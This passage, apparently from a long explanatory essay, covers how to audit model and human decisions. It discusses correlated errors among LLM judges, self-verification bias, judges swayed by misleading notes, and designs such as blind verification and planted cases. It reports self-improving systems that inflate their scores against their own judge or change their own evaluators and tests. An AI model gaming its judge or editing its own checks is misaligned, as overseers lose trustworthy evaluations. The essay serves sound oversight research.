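independent judges. For the nine models that Kohli tested, this comes to 2.2, and it could never exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6, however many similar models joined the panel. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time on one dataset, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On another, the best member beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7%. Even when all nine agreed on the first dataset, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

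The formula doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, a panel of six leading and five small models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, and the three models from different companies to only 1.4. Yet the three-model panel's majority vote was more accurate on RewardBench, at 93.3% compared with 91.5%. The larger panel was more accurate on a set of safety questions, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

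Models also often give the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but 15 random guesses among four options would include the right one about as often, so this is weaker evidence that the group knows the answer than the paper takes it to be.

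### Are shared errors always errors?

If the answer key is wrong on a question, every model that answers correctly counts as wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) gives an example in which the key was B and all four models answered D. Wrong keys therefore make accurate models' errors look more correlated than they are.

Wrong labels can make judges' errors look much more correlated than they are. Suppose two judges each make mistakes on 3% of cases, independently of each other, and 5% of the labels are wrong. Each judge would appear to be right 92% of the time, with an apparent error correlation of 0.59. That is close to what Hossain and colleagues found on RewardBench, so a modest number of bad labels could explain their whole result. When they flipped up to 10% of the labels at random, the correlation hardly changed. But they report this test for the small models, which make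 so many real mistakes that a few bad labels have little effect.

Wrong labels are a less convincing explanation for the correlated errors on the safety questions. The three leading models matched only 71% of those labels, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. About a quarter of the labels would have to be wrong for independent judges to produce these figures. The models may instead share a standard for safe answers that differs from the labellers'. Whether that counts as a shared error depends on whose standard the audit is supposed to apply.

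Choosing a model from a different company may add little independence by itself. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's own Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers a much wider range of models, which agreed more on wrong answers when they shared a developer or architecture or were similar in size. But accurate models also agreed more on their errors. Whether two models share a developer is probably a useful guide to how independent their errors are among models in general, but a poor one among the best models.

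### Checking one's own solutions, a relative's or a stranger's

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, ranging from sudoku to graduate-level science. In the main comparison, 21 models checked their own solutions, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from other families. The verifier received the problem and the proposed solution, reasoned about them, and marked the solution correct or incorrect.

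The study measures a verifier's usefulness by

verifier gain = share of accepted solutions that are right − share of all solutions that are right.

A developer could improve accuracy by asking for new solutions until the verifier accepts one. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of the right solutions and 40% of the wrong ones. Then 77% of accepted solutions are right, a gain of 17 percentage points over the solver alone. If the verifier accepts 70% of the wrong solutions instead, the gain falls to 6 points, even though the verifier agrees with the solver more often (82% of the time, up from 70%).

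Lu and colleagues found that verification helped most when the verifier and solver came from different model families, less when they were different models from the same family, and least when a model checked itself. Models that solved problems better were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves and their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves.

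One reason may be that the models had already checked their work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. A second check would then find fewer remaining errors, even without favouritism.

A strong model's own mistakes may simply be harder to catch than other models' mistakes, as with GPT-5's programs. Lu and colleagues also found that verifiers accepted more wrong solutions from models whose solutions resembled the verifiers' own, even when the models came from different families. This suggests shared ways of reasoning, but similar models may also be closer in ability, so their mistakes may again just be harder to catch.

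In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judge models mark other models' answers to difficult questions without an answer key. They measured each judge's similarity to each model by how often the two gave the same answer, right or wrong, beyond what their accuracy would predict. All nine judges gave higher marks to similar models, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model got more right on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% compared with 41%).

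Similarity can also come from training data. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that judges favour models trained on text that those judges wrote. A developer who uses one company's model both to write training examples and to grade the model trained on them may therefore get an overly favourable audit, even if the two models belong to different families.

A different, competent model can also lose its independence by reading the first model's reasoning. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) added misleading hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a claim that leading experts recommend a wrong answer. With this kind of hint, Qwen2.5-72B was right 66.5% of the time. When GPT-4o reviewed its reasoning and gave the final answer, accuracy rose to 82.8%. When a larger Qwen model reviewed a smaller one, accuracy was 74.0%.

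A developer who tested Kimi-K2.5 only on its own would have expected it to be an even better reviewer than GPT-4o, because it was right 82.0% of the time when it answered alone. But when it reviewed Qwen's reasoning, its accuracy was only 50.0%. Deference to Qwen can't fully explain the drop, since a reviewer that always adopted Qwen's answer would have scored 66.5%.

### When a system improves against its own judge

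Shared errors do more damage when a system repeatedly changes itself to raise its score from a judge. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* analyses systems that propose changes to themselves, score each new version with a development judge, and keep the versions that score higher. The score can rise through luck or bias without the system improving.

To isolate luck, suppose a system tries 99 changes, none of which makes any difference, and adopts each one that scores higher than the current version. If the scoring errors are independent and equally variable, the second score is the highest so far with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/3, and so on. The expected number of adopted changes is

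1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2.

The final version's score is the highest of 100 random draws, so if the errors follow a bell curve, it appears better than the original by about 2.5 standard deviations of the scoring noise. On a 100-question test where the system answers half the questions correctly, one standard deviation is 5 percentage points, so 99 changes that improve nothing would produce an apparent gain of about 12.5 points.

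Real systems usually answer the same development questions each time, so their scoring errors are correlated and the false gain is probably smaller. If the errors were identical, a system would never adopt a worthless change. But luck still seems to matter in practice. When the developers of a system called Athanor re-evaluated 23 of their best candidates, 19 had a first score higher than the average of their later ones.

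Testing the final version on new questions removes the gain from luck, provided the new errors average zero. It doesn't remove the judge's bias if the audit grader shares it. As before, b(c) is the judge's bias in favour of system c, and λ is how much of it the grader shares. Write s₀ for the original system, S for the final one, and E for the average over possible runs. Then

E[audited gain] − E[true gain] = λ · E[b(S) − b(s₀)].

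Suppose the judge overrates the original system by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the final system by 0.20, so its bias grows by 0.15. If λ is 0.5, the audit overstates the improvement by 0.5 · 0.15 = 0.075, and a true gain of 0.02 would look like 0.095. If the judge had overrated both systems equally, the audit would measure the gain correctly.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports such growth in bias. A small Qwen3 model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and trained on those judgments. It had to answer without working through the problem first, which kept its accuracy low. During training, the share of answers its judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

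Judges from other families also accepted more of the wrong answers after the training. In one run, the rate rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge, although neither was used in the training. The published rates imply a λ of about 0.25 for Llama and 0.6 for Gemma. Zhou also tried accepting an answer only if the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all accepted it. Over three runs, this panel accepted an average of 44% of wrong answers before the training and 65% after.

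The judges had the ability to catch these errors. The Qwen judge could solve 93% of the problems, yet it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when Zhou told it to recompute the answer before judging. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted 1.2%. The judges' shared errors apparently came mostly from a tendency to approve plausible solutions.

This remedy depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. If a judge solves each problem independently and accepts only answers that match its own, it accepts a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake, so it can't accept more wrong answers than it gives on those problems. That limit is reassuring for a judge that is right 93% of the time, but not for the medical image models, which mostly repeated their errors when they tried again.

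The system may also change the judge. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* calls this criterion drift. If a judge that passed 60% of a system's outputs becomes more lenient and passes 70%, the score rises even if the outputs are no better. Scoring the old and new versions with the same judge would reveal this. Of 90 studies of self-improving systems that the paper examined, 14 let the system change its own evaluator, rubric or tests, and 8 of those reported no fixed outside reference for the changes.

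Testing an evaluator against a fixed reference may not be enough to make it independent. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), agents and their evaluators evolve together. The evaluator can change only at set points, so scores between those points remain comparable, and the system tests each new evaluator against a fixed reference. But the panel that scored the system's mathematical proofs included its own evolved grader. According to *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, the evolved prover beat a human-engineered one only when that grader was on the panel. Without the grader, the two provers scored about the same, at 4.03 and 4.08.

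### Judges that can look for themselves

A judge with tools can run a program, query a database or open a file to get evidence that doesn't come from another model's opinion. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this evidence protects the judge from a misleading note. Four models judged whether AI agents had completed tasks in five datasets, which covered databases, files, web research, command-line work and software repairs. Automatic tests or other fixed checks supplied the right verdicts.

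Each model first judged every task three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated the procedure with a one-sentence note that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion. Because the note was an outside cue and not the judge's own earlier decision, the experiment resembles open verification more than a self-audit. It does not directly measure models' leniency towards actions in their own earlier turns.

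| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts reversed | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 38% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 11% | 33% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72% | 24% | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 28% | 42% |

Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without the note and the most easily swayed by it. Its reversal rate was 40% with datasets weighted equally, which is the study's headline figure. Some individual results were higher. For example, Qwen3-235B reversed 36 of its 47 correct verdicts on database tasks.

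In one database task, an agent had to add 200 customer records. Without the note, the judge confirmed that all 200 were there with the right values and passed the work with 99% confidence. With the note, it found the same records and acknowledged that the evidence strongly suggested success, but it failed the work, explaining that it deferred to the expert.

Brown and colleagues call this over-trust, meaning that the judge investigates, reaches the right conclusion, and then overrides it. Over-trust accounted for 75% of the harmful reversals by Opus 4.7 and 67% of those by Sonnet 4.6. The other two judges more often stopped investigating too early or invented evidence. A panel of three models sorted the reversals into these categories. Opus 4.7 was both a member and the tie-breaker, so it helped classify its own failures. Brown and colleagues also compared the panel's labels with human labels.

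The Claude judges reversed correct verdicts somewhat more often in cases where they had taken more investigative steps. This doesn't show that investigating made them more suggestible, because difficult cases probably require more steps and also leave more room for doubt. But it does suggest that telling the judges to look harder would not be enough to prevent these reversals.

Notes alleging failure reversed more correct verdicts than notes alleging success on four of the five datasets. The rates were 61% and 34% on database tasks, 53% and 14% on web research, 50% and 18% on file tasks, and 28% and 5% on command-line work. On software repairs, notes alleging success had the higher rate, at 36% compared with 21%. Brown and colleagues suggest that a judge may find it harder to dismiss tests that the agent's work has already passed. The success notes matter more in an audit of approvals, because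 they resemble an original decision to approve bad work.

The size of the effect also depended on the claim's wording and supposed source. A casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed 11% of correct verdicts on average, compared with 31% for the confident expert. In a related test, Sonnet 4.6 had to identify the types of error in a piece of work. It added about twice as many types when a claim was attributed to a domain expert as when the same claim was attributed to an earlier AI judge. An audit that passes on another model's verdict may therefore do less harm than this experiment suggests, but the effect was still substantial.

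Some deference is reasonable, since a real expert would often be right. The notes in this experiment always contradicted the judge, so for Opus 4.7 they were false about three quarters of the time. All four judges also deferred to the notes more often when their first verdict had been wrong. In about a third of those corrections, the note led the judge to make a useful check it had skipped. In a separate comparison, telling Sonnet 4.6 not to defer to earlier reviews cut its harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but also cut its corrections from 30% to 12%.

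## Which audit designs reduce the bias, and at what cost?

Most ways of making an audit more independent have drawbacks, and none addresses every way a decision can influence its own audit.

| Design | What it prevents | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the evaluator before the decision | Picking whoever will agree | Different evaluators for yes and no; shared errors | Almost nothing |
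| One evaluator for both outcomes | A milder check after one outcome | The evaluator's own lean | A poor fit for some cases |
| Random assignment | Picking an evaluator, or playing to a known one | Loyalty to whoever pays; shared errors | A pool of qualified evaluators |
| Hiding the verdict and its author | Deference | Shared errors and expectations | An independent second examination |
| Fresh context | Most self-attribution bias | Shared errors | Processing the text again |
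| Sampling both outcomes at known rates | Groups of cases that nobody checks | The reviewer's mistakes | Reviews of unremarkable cases |
| Planted cases | Ignorance of the error-detection rate | Mistakes unlike the planted ones | Staff time |
| Executable checks | Deference and inconsistency | Whatever no check covers | Writing the checks |

### Fixing who does the checking

The manager could write down which colleague will evaluate her decision before she opens the proposal. This takes almost no effort and stops her from picking whoever will back her. If the evaluator is a language model, she would also have to choose the version, prompt and settings in advance, since each can change the verdict. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examines hypothesis tests that use text labels produced by language models. By changing the model's configuration, a researcher could reach a wrong conclusion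 in more than 94% of cases and a correct one in more than 96%. The paper recommends registering all configurations in advance and reporting the results from every one.

Researchers who have to name their judge in advance can still try several first and name the most favourable one. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that they commit to the first eligible model released after they register their plan, since they can't have tried it yet. However, they have to wait for that model and can't find out beforehand whether it will be good at the task.

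If the manager names the lenient colleague for acceptances and the strict one for rejections in advance, the audit still follows the flattering rule, so the same evaluator has to judge both outcomes. But a decider who knows who will judge can tailor decisions to that person. If the lenient evaluator from the earlier example checks everything, the competent decider gets 61% agreement, while someone who accepts every case gets 67.5% despite being right only half the time. Random assignment between the lenient and strict evaluators removes this advantage. Accepting everything then gets 50% agreement, and the competent decider still gets 61%.

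Random assignment requires a pool of qualified evaluators, and it may send specialised work to someone who doesn't understand it. Someone other than the decider should make the draw, because a decider who can reject a draw can keep drawing until an evaluator agrees with the decision. Random assignment also doesn't stop evaluators from favouring whoever pays them, which is why the reform in Gujarat combined it with central payment and repeat measurements.

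### Hiding the first verdict

The Houston Forensic Science Center began blind verification of firearms evidence in November 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure. The laboratory hides the first examiner's notes and conclusions from the second examiner. The examiners compare conclusions only after both have finished and the section manager has recorded both conclusions. If the conclusions differ, the examiners consult and try to agree. If they can't, a third examiner analyses the evidence independently.

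By the end of 2018, the laboratory had completed 40 blind verifications. Eight led to consultations, and all eight pairs of examiners settled their differences without a third examiner. An auditor who saw only the final conclusions would have found 100% agreement, although the examiners had initially agreed only 80% of the time. With so few cases, the underlying rate of disagreement could be from about 10% to 35%. The verifiers knew that these checks were blind, and managers chose the cases, so the rate in ordinary casework may differ.

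Hundl and colleagues don't give a separate cost for blind verification. The cost is probably modest at a laboratory like Houston's, where a second examiner already looks at the evidence in every comparison. The extra work is masking the notes, recording both conclusions and holding the consultations. A laboratory whose verifiers only read the first examiner's notes would have to add a second examination.

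Using a fresh context can hide the original decision from a language model. Khullar and colleagues point out that the developer then loses the savings that make follow-up questions tempting. According to Song, this approach requires one extra session and no new infrastructure.

However, a fresh context doesn't make a weak reviewer good. In Song's experiment, reviewers missed more than 70% of the planted errors in every arrangement. When Song also showed the fresh reviewer the original request, its F1 was 23.8%, compared with 28.6% without the request. The difference could be chance (p = 0.057), but there is no sign that seeing the request helped.

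Song's comparison between a review in a fresh context and a single review in the original conversation depends on one excluded run. Song excluded this run, a same-conversation review, because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results files, so they may not have been the model's unedited output. With the run included, the fresh context would have done significantly better (p = 0.043). The exclusion seems right, but it leaves the comparison somewhat unsettled.

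### Sampling accepted and rejected cases

An auditor who checks both accepted and rejected cases at recorded rates, which can differ, can weight the results to represent all cases. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* uses example prices of $0.01 for an automated score and $0.20 for a human review. At those prices, scoring 10,000 conversations would cost $100, and human review would add $2,000 for all of them or $200 for a tenth.

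The paper shows that, for a fixed number of reviews, the estimate is most precise if the chance of review is proportional to the typical gap between the automated and human scores. If the gap is usually about 0.4 for refund requests and 0.1 for password resets, refund requests should be four times as likely to be reviewed. In simulations, this kind of rule cut total costs by 48% to 50% compared with reviewing every case at the same rate. The auditor still has to review some password resets, because otherwise nobody would notice if the automated scores for them became unreliable.

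### Planting cases with known answers

Planting cases with known answers lets an auditor calculate the error-detection rate. At the Houston laboratory, a quality division separate from the examiners makes mock cases and slips them into the normal workflow, aiming for 5% of each section's casework. It buys blood with a known alcohol content, fires bullets from guns that the police plan to destroy, and enters volunteers' fingerprints in a local database under false names. Police officers let the division submit requests in their names.

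Between 2015 and 2018, the laboratory completed 861 of these mock cases, in addition to the 40 blind verifications. Examiners recognised 51 of the mock cases (6%), some because the handwriting was too neat for a police officer. One examiner correctly suspected a gun that "smelled familiar", although she had never handled it. The laboratory gave a coffee-shop gift card to anyone who spotted a mock case and charged $1 for a wrong guess.

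Hundl and colleagues report that examiners completed every case satisfactorily, but this standard allows many "inconclusive" answers. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, give results for 51 mock firearms cases, each containing several comparisons. The examiners never matched items from different guns or excluded items from the same gun, but an examiner who answered "inconclusive" every time would also have made neither error. They answered "inconclusive" in 31% of comparisons where the items came from the same gun and in 74% where they came from different guns. The laboratory had deliberately included poor-quality items, and it counted inconclusive answers as satisfactory if they were technically sound.

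The examiners reached a definite conclusion in only 37 of the 143 comparisons between different guns. Even if those comparisons were independent, finding no errors in 37 would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 8%. Auditors can rule out frequent mistakes with fairly few planted cases, but they need many more to rule out rare ones.

Supplies for the whole programme cost about $30,000 in 2018, nearly all of it for blood samples. The laboratory spent about $28,000 that year on outside proficiency tests, in which examiners know they are taking a test. Staff time is probably the larger expense. Hundl and colleagues suggest that a programme like this needs at least two full-time employees.

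Planting errors in a language model's outputs is much cheaper, but planted errors tend to be easier to catch than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a system that decides whether to withhold a model's answers to questions about a database. Checks by a language model withheld 70% to 90% of the planted errors they were meant to catch, but the system withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model actually produced. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a judge of clinical notes scored 0.939 on errors the researchers constructed but 0.827 on errors curated by physicians.

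A judge that objects to everything will also catch every planted error. In the database study, the system had withheld between a third and two-fifths of the answers before anyone planted an error in them. *EngTrace* (2025) addresses this by showing each judge the same step of an engineering solution with and without the planted defect. It counts a catch only if the judge flags the defective version and passes the other.

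To find out whether a model overlooks its own kinds of mistakes, an auditor should also add real mistakes the model has made, confirmed by a person or a test.

### Checks that a computer can run

A program that recomputes a figure isn't influenced by who wrote the figure or whether an expert approved it. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) tested such a program and several language-model judges on the same evidence about research claims, some of which contained planted faults. The program found faults that the judges missed, ran nine to ten times faster, and gave the same verdict every time. Over five runs, one judge gave the same verdict each time on 396 of 504 packets of evidence, and a judge with a calculator did so on only 259.

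These checks cover only the mistakes that someone thought to test for. In the database study, four such checks caught every planted error of the kinds they targeted, yet the whole system still let through more than half of the real wrong answers. The checks can also be wrong, as the faulty answer keys in the physics problems were. If a developer writes the tests after seeing the program's output, the tests may only confirm what the program does. Writing them first avoids this but takes more work, because the developer has to define a right answer before seeing one.

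### Correcting an audit with known error rates

Sometimes the decision has already determined who did the checking, and the audit is finished. An auditor can still recover the accuracy of the decisions from the agreement rate by using the evaluators' error rates. Write r for the share of right decisions that the evaluators endorse, w for the share of wrong decisions that they endorse, and q for the share of decisions that are right. Then agreement = r·q + w·(1 − q), and therefore

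q = (agreement − w) / (r − w).

Under the flattering rule, the lenient evaluator endorses 95% of right yes decisions and 40% of wrong ones, and the strict evaluator does the same for no decisions. An agreement rate of 78.5% therefore implies an accuracy of

(0.785 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 70%,

which is correct. If the rates differed between yes and no decisions, the auditor would apply the formula to each group separately and then combine the results in proportion to the size of the groups.

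The correction works only if the rates are right for the decisions being audited. Among cases with the same true answer, the original decision must not affect how likely the evaluator is to say yes. Suppose the auditor measured the rates in a blind test, but the evaluators in the actual audit knew the decisions and endorsed 60% of the wrong ones instead of 40%. Agreement would rise to 84.5%, and the formula would give an accuracy of 81% instead of 70%. The correction removes the effect of choosing the evaluator, but not the effect of deference that the auditor hasn't measured.

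Measuring the rates can also take a lot of work. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in r and w. For the 2,000 decisions in the example, with r and w measured on 100 right and 100 wrong decisions, the formula gives a 95% interval for accuracy of roughly 62% to 78%. But when 30% of decisions are wrong, the auditor would have to establish the truth for about 333 random decisions to find 100 wrong ones. Those 333 answers alone would show the decider's accuracy to within about 5 percentage points. The correction is therefore most useful when the rates come from earlier work or when the evaluator is more accurate than these two.

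Lee and colleagues show that an auditor can reuse a judge's error rates on a new set of answers with a different share of right ones, as long as the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is right. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which that condition fails and the correction increases the error. Two models answered biology questions, and Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. Mistral Large judged the answers, and its verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49.

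The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its Youden's J (r − w) was 9 points for Gemma and 38 for Qwen. The correction divides by J, so when J is small, a modest error in the rates can produce a large error in the result. Using separate rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the new interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, too wide to show which model was ahead.

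The formula also can't help much when the judge finds no failures, because a failure rate of 0% doesn't show that the judge can catch any. *Catching One in Five* (2026) argues that someone who gets this result can't put any limit on the true rate without independent human checks. This is a little too strong. If the judge is known to catch 20% of failures and never raises false alarms, finding no failures in 1,000 cases would limit the true rate to about 1.5%.

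### Testing for dependence with a crossed subsample

An auditor can use a crossed subsample to measure how much the choice of evaluator inflated agreement, even without knowing which decisions were right. The auditor draws some yes and some no decisions at random and has both evaluators judge each case without seeing the decision. In the example, the usual evaluators would endorse 78.5% of these decisions and the swapped ones would endorse 43.5%. Half the gap, 17.5 points, is the extra agreement from the flattering rule. A subsample of 200 cases requires only 200 more verdicts, because the usual evaluators have already judged every case, and it would measure the inflation to within about 4 points.

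If the auditor also establishes the truth for the subsample, they can check whether the evaluator's error rates depend on the decision. If they don't, the lenient evaluator should say yes to about 95% of the true yes cases, whether the decider accepted or rejected them. Suppose the evaluator instead says yes to 95% of those the decider accepted but only 80% of those the decider rejected. The gap could come from errors the two share or, if the evaluator knew the decisions, from deference. To tell these apart, the auditor can reveal the decision to the evaluator for a random half of the cases. Deference would appear only in that half, whereas shared errors would appear in both.

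Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, similarly tested an automatic scorer. Six models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, then received different follow-up prompts. The scorer flagged replies that made unsupported claims. Measured against another language model as the reference, it had an F1 of 0.916 across all the prompts, but the share of acceptable replies it wrongly flagged ranged from 2.6% after one prompt to 33.3% after another.

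The scorer's error in comparing two prompts, a and c, is b(a) − b(c), where

b = (share of acceptable replies wrongly flagged) · (1 − p) − (share of bad replies missed) · p,

and p is the share of replies that really are bad. The same formula works if a and c are yes and no decisions. Errors that are equally common in both groups can still distort the comparison if p differs between them.

With only 48 replies per prompt, the differences in wrongly flagged replies were not statistically significant. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference would take about 292 acceptable replies per prompt. A second audit therefore used 300 matched cases, in which the same model had answered the same question under each prompt. The scorer measured 9.3 points more unsupported claims under a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge than under a neutral one. The reference model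 measured a difference of 2.3 points, which could easily be zero. Relative to this reference, which could also be wrong, the scorer overstated the difference by 7 points (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8).

For another pair of prompts, Crayton tried to correct the scorer's result with the rates from the smaller audit. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −15 to 20. When the reference model rated the matched cases directly, the difference was 7 points, with an interval from 2 to 12. If an auditor can obtain a few hundred reliable verdicts, using them for the comparison itself is often better than using them for a correction.

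A small crossed subsample can miss dependence that is large enough to matter, so finding none is weak evidence that there is none. On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no significant difference in how well Mistral Large judged the two models, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were almost equally accurate.

### Choosing a reviewer by what happens to the answers

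All these designs assume that the evaluator grades a decision, but in practice a reviewer often replaces the decision with their own. Bui and Mai (2026), in *Who Should Verify?*, studied models that read another model's draft answer and then gave their own. Two of them, Haiku-4-5 and GPT-5.4-mini, had each answered 803 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly when working alone, so these scores gave developers no reason to prefer either.

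The draft answers came from a third model, which was right on 786 of the questions.

| Reviewer | Alone | Draft errors corrected | Right drafts spoiled | Right after reading the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku-4-5 | 803 | 98 | 122 | 762 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 803 | 93 | 66 | 813 |

GPT-5.4-mini ended 51 correct answers ahead. Keeping the draft would have been better than using Haiku-4-5's review, but either model's independent answers would have beaten the draft. The drafts came with a justification, so the experiment doesn't show whether the answer or the reasoning misled Haiku-4-5. It does show that a reviewer needs testing under the conditions in which it will be used. Bui and Mai got 2.9 percentage points higher accuracy on new questions when they chose reviewers by how well the models answered after reading the draft, rather than by stand-alone scores. On a set of numerical reports,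 the two methods did equally well.

Bui and Mai also show how to choose between procedures with fewer verified answers. If two procedures give the same answer to a question, verifying it can't show which procedure is better, so the auditor has to check only the questions on which they disagree. The auditor can stop once the remaining disagreements couldn't put another procedure ahead of the current leader by more than an acceptable margin. With a margin of one percentage point, their method needed about 223 verified answers out of 700 on average, compared with 599 when it picked questions at random.

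The savings disappear if the auditor wants to know how good the better procedure is. One test compared two procedures on 48 reports that a model had written about the accuracy of electricity forecasts in Singapore. One procedure kept the figure in the report, and the other replaced it with the latest result from the model's calculations. The two gave the same figure in 43 reports. Bui and Mai recomputed the other five from the original data and found that both figures were wrong every time, so the procedures were exactly tied, but this didn't show how many of the 43 shared figures were right.

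They then recomputed all 48. Each procedure was right on only eight (17%), although the two agreed on 43 (90%). In 35 of those agreements, both had the same wrong figure. The first check, which showed that the procedures were tied, used 280 records of electricity demand. The second, which showed that the reports were mostly wrong, used 2,688, almost ten times as many.

### A protocol for auditing a model's past outputs

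A developer who wants to audit a model's answers, or the decisions of an automated reviewer, could proceed as follows.

1. Before looking at any verdicts, write down what counts as a right answer, how to count inconclusive verdicts, and which evaluator to use, including its version, prompt and settings.
2. Have a computer draw the cases from both accepted and rejected outputs. Record each case's chance of selection, and give every kind of case some chance.
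3. Run executable checks wherever they exist.
4. Give the remaining cases to the evaluator in a fresh context, without the first verdict or the author's name. If it can solve the task, have it write down its own answer before it sees the model's.
5. Mix in planted errors, matching cases without errors, and real past mistakes by the same model.
6. Give a random subsample to a second evaluator, and have people or tests establish the truth for some of those cases, including ones where everyone agrees.
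7. Record every first verdict before any discussion. If the standard turns out to be faulty, apply the correction to every case.

Few developers will be able to take all of these steps. The second and sixth are probably the last to drop, because without them the developer can't tell how the unchecked cases differ or how many mistakes the evaluator misses. When good human reviewers are scarce, a small random sample of their verdicts is more useful than a large number of verdicts on cases chosen because something looked wrong.

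If no ideal evaluator is available, the developer should report who or what did the checking, how it was chosen and what it knew. The report should give agreement separately for accepted and rejected outputs, the number of inconclusive verdicts, and the cases nobody could check. It should also give the evaluator's measured error rates and the number of cases behind them. Fiedler advises developers to weaken their claims when these measurements look bad, rather than search for the correction that gives the most favourable result.

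When the evaluator's error rates are unknown, the developer can report a range for the model's accuracy. Suppose the evaluator endorses 78.5% of the model's decisions overall, 95% of the right ones, and somewhere between 20% and 60% of the wrong ones. The model's accuracy could then be anywhere from 53% to 78%.
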